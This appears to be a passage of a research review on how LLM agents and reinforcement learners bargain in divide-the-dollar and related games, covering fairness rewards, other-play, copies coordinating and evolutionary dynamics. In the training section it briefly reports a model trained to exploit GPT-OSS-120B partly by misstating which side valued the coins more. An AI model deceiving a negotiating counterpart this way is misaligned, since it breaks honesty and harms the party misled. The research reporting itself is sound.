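The ordinary game also makes it hard to tell how far ahead a player was thinking. The best reply to a demand of 60 is 40, and the best reply to 40 is 60, so a player who thinks two steps ahead makes the same demand as one who hasn't thought about the partner at all. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* largely avoids this problem with a modified game that still pays the lower demand, at a reduced rate, when the total is too high. If the partner demands 20 out of 20, the best reply is 19, the best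 reply to that is 18, and so on down to 11, after which the next step is 9. A demand of 17 then suggests three steps of reasoning. The benchmark can measure anticipation this way, but it rewards players for undercutting each other, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can reach a compatible split.

### How reasoning about fairness shapes repeated play

Some models explicitly discuss fairness when deciding what to do. Across all of Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 used the word 4.7 times per 1,000 words of reasoning, and GPT-5 Nano used it 0.2 times. But fairness alone can't explain why Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41%, since an agent concerned only with fairness would normally demand half in a symmetric game.

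*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from Gemini Pro agents playing two games that reward restraint. In the first, a market game like the one in Martin and colleagues' study, firms earn more if both limit output. In the second, agents bid for shares of a resource and could all save money by bidding less.

In one run of the market game, both agents produced 5 units in round 1, the Nash equilibrium, and earned 25 each. Agent 1 then cut its output to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, so agent 1's profit fell to 24 and agent 2's rose to 30. Over the next two rounds, agent 1 cut further to 3.75 and agent 2 cut to 4. By round 5 both produced 3.75 units, the best joint outcome, and earned about 28 each.

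Yao and colleagues then tested how an agent reacts to a change in its partner's behaviour by making the partner produce 5.6 units in round 6. The agent responded by raising its own output to 5. When they made the partner cut back to 2.5 in round 7, the agent returned to 3.75. As the game neared its end, the agent acted more selfishly, and in the final round it chose the output that maximised its own profit.

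From these choices and the agents' written reasoning, Yao and colleagues built a formula for what an agent seems to maximise. In a two-player game it is

own payoff + θ × partner's estimated payoff − (γ/2) × (own action − partner's action)².

The weight θ measures concern for the partner's payoff. It rises as the partner cooperates and falls towards the last round. The weight γ measures how strongly the agent prefers to act like its partner, and it rises after the partner takes too much. The researchers fitted these weights to the same behaviour they wanted to explain, so the formula is better as a description of that behaviour than as proof of what happens inside the model.

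A preference for acting alike works well in the market game, where both firms gain by producing the same moderate amount, but badly in divide-the-dollar unless the partner demands half. If the partner demands 60 of the 100 tokens, matching that demand means no deal, while demanding 40 would share all the tokens. If the partner demands 36, matching it leaves 28 tokens unclaimed. Mutual concessions can also go too far. Two players who both cut their demands from 60 to 40 avoid failure but leave 20 tokens unclaimed, and further cuts waste more.

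Some models similarly copy their partner in Affonso's cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in under 5% after its opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case. Unlike most models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). These differences suggest that models would also adjust to a partner's demands in different ways. However, a model that copies well in a prisoner's dilemma could do poorly in a game where the best reply to a high demand is a low one.

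Cooperation also depended heavily on the prompt. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in the current round only, play moved to the Nash equilibrium. When they asked agents to maximise total profit over all rounds without further advice, the agents changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The prompt they give for the cooperative version of the resource game includes an explanation that everyone gains from lower bids and advice to punish exploitation. The results therefore show that a model can follow and develop a strategy of fair restraint, but they are weaker evidence that it would choose one unprompted.

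The agents still chose similar actions when they valued the good slightly differently, but they switched abruptly to selfish best replies when the difference was large. Behaviour could therefore also change sharply in a demand game between players who value the surplus differently, although we can't infer the size of that change from a market game.

### Playing against a copy

Copies of one model should find an equal split easy to reach, because both are likely to make the same demand, and half is the best demand for both to make. Copies have more trouble when the good outcomes require them to do different things.

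Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* with 13 models playing one-shot games, none of which was a demand game. Each model was told that the other player was a copy of itself, but the two could not communicate. Scores run from −1 for the worst possible outcome, through 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium, to 1 for the best joint outcome. The researchers rotated the labels on the options so that copies couldn't coordinate just by picking whichever came first.

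Several open-weight models did well when both copies needed to choose the same action and badly when they needed to choose different ones. In games where matching choices hurt both players, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. Larger models weren't consistently better. In Battle of the Sexes, where copies also often clashed in *GT-HarmBench*, the small Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88.

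The two newest hosted models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the seven, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, Battle of the Sexes, and a game about paying for a public good. So copies of a model can take different roles, particularly when the payoff table lets them tell their positions apart.

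This problem would reduce what two copies earn in a demand game where the only possible demands are 40 and 60 out of 100 tokens. They share all 100 if one demands 40 and the other 60. If they can't tell their roles apart, they can at best choose independently with the same probabilities. In the symmetric equilibrium, each demands 60 a third of the time, and they share 80 tokens on average. The most they could share on average is about 83, by each demanding 60 a sixth of the time. Adding a demand of 50 removes the problem, provided that both copies choose it.

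Repeated play gives copies of the same model another way to coordinate. If they happen to make different demands in one round, they can use that round to assign roles or start taking turns. But copies that always respond identically to the same history will keep making the same demand. Some randomness in their answers is therefore useful at first, though it would disturb an agreement they had already reached.

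Similarity helped the copies in Potter and colleagues' study because the game had an obvious solution that required both players to do the same thing. A developer shouldn't expect the same advantage in a negotiation where one side has to accept less than the other.

### Tough opponents and stronger models

A model that bargains well with copies of itself may still be easy to exploit. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* by treating the choice of bargaining agent as a game in its own right. Pairs of agents negotiated how to divide items that the two sides valued differently. The researchers used the results to estimate what every agent earns against every other, then looked for equilibria in the choice of agent.

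Suppose everyone in a demand game uses an agent that demands 36 out of 100. An owner who switches to an agent that demands 64 earns 64 instead of 36, so the original choice isn't an equilibrium. If everyone uses an agent that demands 50, an owner who switches to a higher demand earns nothing, so that choice can last.

Smithline and colleagues compared nine language model variants with reinforcement learners and simple scripted bargainers. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called "Tough" exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Prompts with more strategic guidance reduced obvious mistakes. These are older models, and the agents negotiated over several items, so the ranking may not hold for current models or for demand games.

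An opponent that always demands 64 would still be a useful test in a demand game, but agents would score well against it by showing the same flexibility that stubborn agents can exploit.

Tests of more than 30 models suggest that more capable agents raise the total value that players obtain, but also take more from weaker partners. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports these tests, which cover more than 5,000 multi-turn games of item allocation, treaty bargaining and budgeting. Play shifted from fair to exploitative among current frontier models. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games, and giving models more computation to reason with didn't reliably improve their results.

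The same change could easily happen in a demand game. Two cautious models that each demand 36 of 100 tokens share 72% of the surplus equally. If a stronger model replaces one of them, detects the unclaimed tokens and demands 64, the pair shares the whole surplus, but the stronger model gets all 28 additional tokens.

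## Can training make agents choose fair and compatible splits?

Training can make agents fairer or better at agreeing with partners they have never met, but a method that achieves one often does little for the other. In a symmetric game such as divide-the-dollar, developers can achieve both by training agents to ignore arbitrary labels, provided other developers do the same. This method stops helping once the players value the surplus differently.

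Suppose an agent joins a group as player 2, and the group always gives player 1 2/3 of the surplus. If its developer trained it to demand half, its demand is fair, but both players get nothing. If its developer trained it to demand 1/3, the pair shares the whole surplus, but unequally. In a group that splits equally, the agent that demands half would be both fair and compatible.

### Rewarding equal outcomes

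The most direct intervention is to change the reward. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, used a formula that economists developed to describe people who dislike inequality. With two players, player i's reward is

xᵢ − α × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ is what player i receives and xⱼ is what the other player receives. The penalty for getting less than the other player depends on α, and the penalty for getting more depends on β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the values in most of their experiments, the three-demand game gives these rewards:

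| Demands | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The unequal convention survives because player 2 would still get zero instead of 0.13 if it demanded more, and player 1's reward would drop to 0.45 if it lowered its demand to 1/2.

A dislike of being ahead has less effect in a demand game than in an ultimatum game. When an ultimatum proposer gives up a dollar, the responder gets it, so the gap between them shrinks by two dollars. The proposer therefore prefers an equal split once β, the weight on this dislike, exceeds 0.5. When the richer player in a demand game claims a dollar less, nobody gets that dollar and the gap shrinks by only one dollar, so β would have to exceed 1 for that player to prefer the smaller claim. De Jong and colleagues rule out such values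 because players would then throw away their own money just to reduce inequality.

A strong dislike of being behind breaks the unequal convention. If α is above 1, the poorer player finds a share of 1/3 worse than nothing, and would rather demand half and leave both players with nothing. But two players who both demand 2/3 can now keep doing so forever, because neither is willing to take 1/3 to end the failures.

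De Jong and colleagues tested the formula with learners that each keep a bell curve of possible demands. In every round, the players try the demands at the centres of their curves and then a random draw from each curve, and each player moves its centre towards whichever demand earned more. The table shows average payoffs out of 100 over 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds:

| Game | Average payoffs | Runs that kept a valid agreement |
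|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, β = 0.7, no rejection allowed | 50.1 and 49.9 | 100% |
| Ultimatum, β = 0.3, no rejection allowed | 100 and 0 | 100% |
| Ultimatum, β = 0.3, rejection allowed | 72.3 and 27.7 | 100% |
| Demand game, original learning rule | 46.5 and 46.6 | 0% |
| Demand game, modified learning rule | 48.2 and 48.2 | 100% |

The ultimatum results follow the formula closely. In the demand game, both rows used the same fairness formula, and changing the learning rule restored the agreement. The original rule adjusted demands too much when a slightly higher demand turned a good reward into zero. The modified rule limits the size of each adjustment and lowers a player's demand when both demands it tried have failed.

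Fairness probably didn't produce the near-equal split either. With α at 0.6, the formula makes any share of at least 27 acceptable, and all the reported runs started at 50–50. De Jong and colleagues write that other workable starting points made no significant difference, but they give no figures for the two-player game. When the starting demands were incompatible, the modified learners all ended up demanding nothing. The option to reject an unfair result may have helped a little in games with three or four players, where every run kept an agreement with the option and 93% did without it.

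### How strong should a fairness reward be?

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, varied the strength of a simpler fairness reward. Their Q-learners play an ultimatum game with fixed roles and the same options as in Zheng and colleagues' study, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Each learner keeps one table of values for money and another for fairness, and earns a fairness bonus whenever both players receive the same amount. It chooses the action with the highest value of

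(1 − ω) × money value + ω × fairness value.

With a bonus of 0.2, the learners ended up as follows:

| Fairness weight ω | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 85% offer half | About 85% insist on half |
| 0.2 | Most offer half, some offer 0.3 | Most insist on half, some accept 0.3 |
| 0.5 | Nearly all offer half | Most would accept 0.3 |
| 0.8 | Nearly all offer half | Most insist on half, some would accept 0.3 |

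The top row shows that these learners were already reasonably fair without the bonus. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that this earlier result also held when the players alternated roles or drew them at random. The bonus mainly removed the remaining low offers.

Responders became more forgiving at the middle fairness weight (ω), and a one-round calculation suggests why. Once nearly all proposers offer half, a low offer is usually a random experiment. Accepting 0.3 is worth 0.3 × (1 − ω), while refusing it is worth 0.2 × ω, because both players then get zero, which counts as equal. Accepting is therefore better only when ω is below 0.6. When only fairness counted, responders chose all three minimums about equally often, including 0.8, a minimum that made any offer of half fail.

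This flaw would do more damage in a demand game. Suppose that two players of the three-demand game have the same bonus and a fairness weight of 0.8. Against a demand of 2/3, demanding 1/3 is worth 0.07, and demanding 2/3, which makes both players fail, is worth 0.16. Against a demand of 1/3, demanding 2/3 is worth 0.13 and demanding 1/3 is worth 0.23. Copying the partner's demand is then always a best response, so the pair could settle on 1/3 each or 2/3 each as easily as on half. This happens whenever the fairness weight is above 0.625. Giving the bonus only for successful deals would stop the pair from settling on 2/3 each, but not on 1/3 each.

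Zhang and colleagues also gave the fairness bonus to responders alone and let proposers see only their own last offer. With no bonus, both sides settled on 0.3, so hiding the responder's last choice was enough to remove the fairness that the learners otherwise reached on their own. As the responders' fairness weight and bonus increased, both sides moved to half. One player's training can therefore change the other's behaviour, although proposers in this game can learn from direct refusals of their offers.

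A learner that guarantees equal outcomes can still fail to reach an agreement. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) proves that in a symmetric game, a learner can make the average outcome symmetric whatever its opponent does. Against a partner that always demands 2/3, the learner could do this by also demanding 2/3, which would leave both with nothing.

### Ignoring arbitrary labels

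Self-play agents can use any visible difference to decide who gets more, such as which player the program lists first. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, prevents this by training each agent with partners whose labels it has shuffled. It looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ that maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, where J is the expected reward.

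Hu and colleagues illustrate other-play with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play agents learn to pick a 1-point lever, but agents from separate training runs pick different ones, so they fail when paired with each other. Strangers who picked at random among those nine would average 0.11 points. Other-play agents pick the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, and they score 0.9 with new partners too.

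In divide-the-dollar, the relabelling that matters swaps player 1 and player 2. Hu and colleagues prove that shuffling one agent's labels gives the same average as shuffling both agents' labels independently. In practice, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) sets out, each agent draws a relabelling at random at the start of an episode and keeps to it. For a pair whose convention gives player 1 the 2/3 share, this produces four equally likely cases:

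| Agent A acts as | Agent B acts as | Demands | Surplus received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Player 2 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 |
| Player 2 | Player 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 |
| Player 1 | Player 1 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | Player 2 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 |

The convention yields an average of 1/3 of the surplus when the swap affects only one agent, and 2/3 over all four cases. The equal split yields the whole surplus in every case, so other-play selects it, even though the two conventions score the same in self-play.

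The equal split does better than any other convention. When roles are random, both agents draw their demands independently from the same distribution, so the demands add up to exactly the whole every time only if both agents always demand half.

Hu and colleagues developed the method for games in which both players receive the same reward. The argument also applies to divide-the-dollar because assigning roles at random gives each agent half of the total on average. An agent that cares only about its own money would therefore rank the conventions in the same order as one that cares about the total.

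Other-play depends on other developers using it too. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes the setting other-play was designed for, in which developers agree on a learning rule and then train their agents separately without sharing random seeds. An other-play agent will demand half, so it will fail to reach a deal with a self-play agent that has learned to demand 2/3.

Other-play also depends on the players being alike. If each unit of the surplus is worth twice as much to player 1 as to player 2, swapping the players changes the payoffs, so the swap is no longer a valid relabelling. Without it, other-play becomes ordinary self-play, which can settle on any exact split. Strictly speaking, even a 1% difference in how the players value the surplus has this effect.

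In asymmetric games such as the concert game, developers can reasonably favour different welfare functions, so no simple rule picks out one agreement. Stastny and colleagues note that these functions can still rule out bad options. If one agreement gives the two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher. But several defensible agreements often remain, and a policy that switches between welfare functions is easier to exploit.

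### Learning an existing convention

An agent about to join an established group could learn the group's convention from examples. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained agents by self-play with an added term in the objective that rewards matching a few recorded actions of the group.

In one game, ten agents drive around a grid and lose points when they collide. Twenty self-play runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. A new agent needed 20 recorded actions, two from each driver, to learn the correct side. Imitation alone did much worse, because 20 actions are too few to learn how to drive. In another game, agents could hunt a stag together or gather plants alone. Self-play never led to joint hunting, but agents often learned it from a moderate number of examples.

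These experiments don't include bargaining, and Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with conflicting interests to future work. In principle, the three-demand game should be easy, because a single recorded demand reveals the convention if the group splits the surplus exactly and the agent knows the roles. But the agent would learn to follow that convention whether or not it was fair. If the group gave player 2 only 1/3, an agent in that role would learn to demand 1/3.

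A developer with some control over the group could supply better examples. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014) replaced the fairness formula with agents that never change their strategy and serve as examples for the learners. They reasoned that any strategy works once enough agents share it, so the fixed agents can steer the group towards the strategy that people want. Learners reached agreement more easily when they could drop partners who treated them badly.

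### Choosing the training partners

Training with many different partners makes an agent less dependent on one partner's habits, but what it learns depends on the mix of partners. Suppose 20% of the training partners demand 2/3 of the surplus and the rest demand 1/2. Demanding 1/2 then earns 0.40 on average, more than the 0.33 from demanding 1/3. If 40% of the partners demand 2/3, demanding 1/2 earns only 0.30, and the agent learns to demand 1/3. It will then reach a deal with everyone in that pool, but if every developer trains against a similar pool, their agents will all demand 1/3 and leave a third of the surplus unclaimed when they meet.

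The mix of training partners matters even more for agents that account for their partner's learning, as LOLA does. Such agents can learn to extort partners that simply adapt, but other extorters push them back towards cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that selfish agents learned to cooperate when they trained in a group with both kinds of partner.

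In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as a learning rule, which tells an agent how to change its policy after each match. The network trained against copies of itself 40% of the time, ordinary learners 40% of the time, and agents with nearly fixed behaviour the other 20%. They then tested it against ordinary learners and rival methods for influencing an opponent's learning.

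In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents using the rule played fairly with copies of themselves, cooperating in 93% of rounds, and agents whose rules came from separate training runs did similarly well together. However, an agent using the rule exploited an ordinary learner. It ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 93%.

Lee and colleagues also used Chicken, which is closer to a demand game. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get nothing, as when two players both demand 2/3. Agents using two of the rival methods had trained only against ordinary learners and had learned to drive straight. Agents using the new rule, which had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, didn't give way to them, so the agents mostly crashed. A version that trained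 on Chicken against copies of itself learned to swerve. But a habit of yielding does less harm in Chicken than in a demand game, because two swerving drivers get the highest total payoff, while two low demands leave some of the money unclaimed.

Learning rules of this kind may also do little to change an unfair split that a pair has already settled on. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* states that its method preserves Nash equilibria, so its updates would not pull agents away from a 2/3–1/3 split they had already reached. LOLA, by contrast, has difficulty staying at stable outcomes, according to *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), and Stastny and colleagues point out that, without modification, it would fail to coordinate even in the symmetric concert game.

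### Prompting language models

Prompting is the easiest way to change a language model's behaviour, and a model can work out a sensible choice when paired with a stranger without special training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 had to match an unseen partner's choice, and nine matching pairs of options, numbered 2 to 10, had equal payoffs. It chose 6 because that was the midpoint and it reasoned that other models would do the same. In divide-the-dollar, this reasoning leads to demanding half the dollar.

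A preference for equal division can also replace thinking about what the partner needs. In the resource game that Yao, Zou and Hawkins studied, both agents requested the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, an unequal division would have been better for the pair because the agents had different projects. Sonnet 4.5 made equal requests most often and GPT-5 Mini least often. A prompt that only recommends equal shares could make these suboptimal outcomes more common.

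Shapira and colleagues found that when the prompt gave the model a fairness-minded role, base models still predicted human choices in bargaining and negotiation better than aligned models in 98 of 102 comparisons. A selfish role also made little difference. The study tested only predictions, but an agent that misjudges what people will accept could easily make demands that fail.

### Training language models on division games

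*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* offers the most detailed evidence on training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, including some that had started out more cooperative. In the game with hats, books and balls, they learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, even those they valued less. In a game with coins, they told each other honestly how much they valued the coins and then asked for all of them.

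The study's remedy is a version of Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. The method changes the weight that training gives to an action from the agent's own advantage to

own advantage + partner's advantage × record,

where the record is a sum of the agent's own past advantages that counts recent rounds most. For example, suppose a concession costs the agent 0.05 and helps the partner by 0.3. If the record is +0.2, the weight is +0.01 and the agent becomes slightly more likely to concede. If the record is −0.2, the weight is −0.11 and it becomes less likely to. The agent thus learns to reward partners who have treated it well.

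In the game with hats, books and balls, these average rewards followed:

| Agent and partner | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with a copy | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Trained agent with one that always cooperates | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Trained agent with one that asks for everything | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Always cooperates, with one that asks for everything | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Two that ask for everything | 82.5 | 82.5 |

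The trained agents did well when paired with copies of themselves and lost little to greedy partners, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators. Prompting the same model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either division game.

The result in this game depended on varied partners. Each agent sometimes trained against earlier versions of itself, and without them average rewards fell from 111 to 83, about what greedy agents earn. But the earlier versions did not help without the reciprocity term, and removing these versions made almost no difference in the coin game.

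The agents also resisted exploitation. When the researchers froze a trained agent and trained a new model against it, the new model learned to cooperate. The same procedure taught a model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, partly by misstating which of the two valued the coins more.

These results are weaker evidence about agents that did not train together. The tables pair agents only with others from the same numbered training run, so they do not show whether two separately trained reciprocators would agree. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed in all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3. The game's proportional sharing rule also matters, because a demand game would punish greed more during training but agents would lose more from every misunderstanding.

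Other researchers train models to get good deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains that the reward must cover both the rules of the negotiation and the quality of the deal, since a model can follow every rule and still accept a bad price. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a trained model with 30 billion parameters captured more than twice as much of the surplus as far larger general models, including GPT-5.4, and kept its advantage against hostile counterparts. Its reward increased with the surplus it captured, so the training taught it to reach deals with unfamiliar partners and to take as much as it could.

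## What does evolutionary theory predict for populations of copied and retrained agents?

When many agents bargain with one another and their owners copy the successful ones, evolutionary theory predicts that the equal split is the most likely result. But it also predicts that about 28% to 38% of starting mixtures, depending on which demands are available, will lead to a lasting mixture of high and low demanders that wastes part of the surplus. The equal split becomes more likely when copies of the same agent often meet. If agents have fixed roles, such as buyer and seller, they may settle on a split that wastes nothing but always favours one side.

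Evolutionary game theory describes a large population whose members meet in pairs, play a game and earn payoffs. Strategies that earn more become more common. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, points out that cultural evolution and social learning can work the same way as genetic evolution. Copying software can also work this way.

### How copying and retraining fit the models

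| What happens to AI agents | Closest model | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Owners replace weak agents with copies of successful ones | Replicator dynamics | Owners may not know what other agents earn |
| Developers retrain agents against their current partners | Best reply | Training may stop short of the best demand |
| Training produces unintended demands | Mutation | One faulty training run changes every copy at once |
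| Some agents always buy and others always sell | Two populations | One model may play both roles |

Copying successful agents requires knowing which ones succeed. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, imitation models assume that individuals share their strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic. The review cites experiments in which people based decisions on what others did rather than what they earned. A company can compare the earnings of its own agents, but it usually knows much less about a rival's. A company that copies an agent also has to copy the whole model, including behavior unrelated to bargaining.

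Retraining resembles best reply, in which an agent switches to the demand that would earn the most against the present population. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent toward that demand, often in small steps, so light retraining may change its behaviour only slightly. Its partners may also have changed by the time the developer releases it.

Mutation models usually assume that individuals make rare, independent errors. Training noise can also introduce new demands, but if a developer deploys a million copies of a model, every copy inherits the same error.

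### The replicator equation and reinforcement learning

In the replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads faster the more its earnings exceed the population average. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, gives the equation as

ẋᵢ = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax].

Here xᵢ is the share of the population making demand i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, and A is the payoff table. (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff to demand i against a random partner, and x·Ax is the population's average payoff. Suppose 20% of agents demand half and earn 0.40 while the population average is 0.30. Their share then grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points per unit of time. The share of a demand that nobody makes stays at zero unless mutation introduces it.

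A single reinforcement learner can follow the same equation. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a version of a psychological learning model from the 1950s converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. The simplest rule of this kind shows why. Suppose a learner makes demand i with probability pᵢ and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. It raises pᵢ by θu(1 − pᵢ) and cuts the probability of every other demand by a fraction θu, where θ sets the step size. So pᵢ rises when demand i earns something and falls when another demand does. Averaging over the learner's choices, the expected change in pᵢ is

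θpᵢ × (average reward from i − average reward overall).

This is the replicator equation with one learner's probabilities in place of population shares.

The match holds as the steps become very small and the learner takes correspondingly many of them, so that luck averages out. Börgers and Sarin add in a working-paper version that the learning model reaches this limit only under further conditions. With larger steps, early luck can push one demand's probability close to 1, after which the learner hardly ever tries anything else. Roth–Erev learning also compares a demand's reward with the average, but its steps shrink as rewards accumulate.

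In this result, each learner corresponds to a whole population, so two learners that play each other are like two populations adapting to each other. A program that plays both sides and gets no information about which side it is on is like a single population.

### How a single population gets stuck

In the three-demand game, suppose shares a, b and c of a large population demand 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 respectively, and partners meet at random. These demands then earn 1/3, (1 − c)/2 and 2a/3 on average.

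If half the population demands 1/3 of the surplus and the other half demands 2/3, average payoffs are the same as when two players each choose between those demands with equal probability. Everyone averages 1/3, while an agent that demanded half would average only 1/4. On average, a third of the surplus is lost. Three quarters of that loss comes from meetings between two high demanders, and the rest from meetings between two low demanders.

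This mixed population is stable. If the share of high demanders rises to 55%, their demands succeed only 45% of the time, so they earn 0.30, less than low demanders, and become less common again. If their share falls to 45%, they earn 0.37 and their share rises again.

Demanding half earns more than demanding 1/3 only while fewer than a third of the population demands 2/3. The table below follows three populations through ten generations. In each generation, a demand's new share of the population is its old share times its earnings, divided by the population's average earnings.

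| Starting shares demanding 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 | Share demanding 1/2 after ten generations | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 94% | Everyone demands 1/2 |
| 40%, 10% and 50% | 2% | Mixed state |
| 90%, 5% and 5% | 9% | Mixed state |

The bottom row shows that high demanders can spread in a population of modest demanders. They do best at first because nearly every partner demands little enough for both demands to be met. Agents that demand half also gain, but their share peaks at about 12% of the population and then declines, because by then too many others demand 2/3. Some language models in Affonso's study demanded well under half on average, and a market full of such models could be easy for high demanders to enter.

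Wagner followed the replicator dynamics from 50,000 random starting points in the three-demand game. About 71.7% led to the equal split, which leaves about 28% for the mixed state. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran 100,000 random starts of a game in which two players divide ten dimes. More demands create more mixtures in which a population can get stuck:

| Final state | Share of runs | Efficiency |
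|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% | 1.0 |
| Mixture of 4 and 6 | 27.5% | 0.8 |
| Mixture of 3 and 7 | 8.8% | 0.6 |
| Mixture of 2 and 8 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| Mixture of 1 and 9 | 0.04% | 0.2 |

The low demand in each mixture determines its efficiency. A low demander always gets what it asks for, and in a stable mixture the high demanders average the same amount. In the mixture of 4 and 6, for example, two thirds of the population demands 4, and both groups average 4 dimes.

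The larger menu makes an equal split less likely, but its most common mixture, 4 and 6, wastes only a fifth of the money, compared with a third in the three-demand game. Averaged over all starting points, efficiency is about 0.90 with ten dimes and 0.91 with three demands. Alexander and Skyrms tried finer and coarser menus and found that 57% to 63% of starting points led to the equal split. These percentages weight every starting mixture equally, so they aren't forecasts for a real market, where developers choose the starting demands.

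### When copies often meet each other

Assortment can break up the mixed state. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Low demanders still earn 1/3. A high demander now succeeds only when it draws a random partner that demands 1/3, so it earns (2/3)(1 − r)a. The two types earn the same when (1 − r)a = 1/2.

Now add a rare agent that demands half. With probability r it meets a copy of itself and earns 1/2. With probability (1 − r)a it meets a low demander and also earns 1/2. Since (1 − r)a is 1/2, its average is

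r/2 + 1/4.

The newcomer's payoff exceeds 1/3 when r is above 1/6. At r = 0.2 it earns 0.35 and spreads. This is consistent with the simulations in D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, where the mixed state virtually disappeared when all three types had an assortment of 0.2.

For AI agents, this suggests that a new model can succeed by demanding half in a market where nobody else does, provided that its copies deal with each other often enough. That could happen if a trading platform supplied the same assistant to both sides of many deals. Popularity alone doesn't count as assortment, because a model with 40% of the market meets its own copies 40% of the time by chance, which still gives r = 0.

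Assortment can also be negative when there are few agents. In Skyrms's example, a population has two agents of each of two types, and because no agent can meet itself, each has a 2/3 chance of meeting the other type. In general, N agents who meet at random have an assortment of −1/(N − 1). If five companies each field one agent and no company deals with itself, r = −1/4. This effect disappears if copies sold to different customers can meet.

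D'Arms and colleagues object to the assumption that every type assorts. Agents that demand half gain by meeting each other, but those that demand 2/3 gain by avoiding each other, and those that demand 1/3 earn the same whomever they meet. When D'Arms and colleagues gave an assortment of 0.2 only to the agents demanding half, the mixed state returned. High and low demanders are again equally common in that state, so a rare agent that demands half earns 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.30, which is less than the 1/3 the others earn. It would need an assortment above 1/3 to spread.

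When high demanders could avoid each other to the same degree, the set of starting points leading to the mixed state grew by about 67%. It grew by another 13% when being choosy reduced an agent's payoff.

How far this objection applies to AI agents depends on who picks the partners. A platform that pairs agents that run the same software would create assortment for every type. But if agents can identify the model they face and refuse to deal with it, the tough ones will look for modest partners.

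### Buyers and sellers

Fixed roles make the mixed state unstable. Suppose half of the buyers and half of the sellers demand 1/3, and everyone else demands 2/3. If the share of buyers demanding 2/3 then rises by chance to 55%, sellers who demand 2/3 earn 0.30, less than the 0.33 they would earn by demanding 1/3. Low demands therefore spread among sellers. Once 55% of sellers demand 1/3, buyers who demand 2/3 earn 0.37, and high demands spread among buyers. Each change strengthens the other until every buyer demands 2/3 and every seller demands 1/3.

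In a single population, high demands earn less as they become more common, because the agents making them meet each other more often. When buyers and sellers form separate populations, buyers never meet other buyers, so high demands by buyers don't earn less for this reason as they spread.

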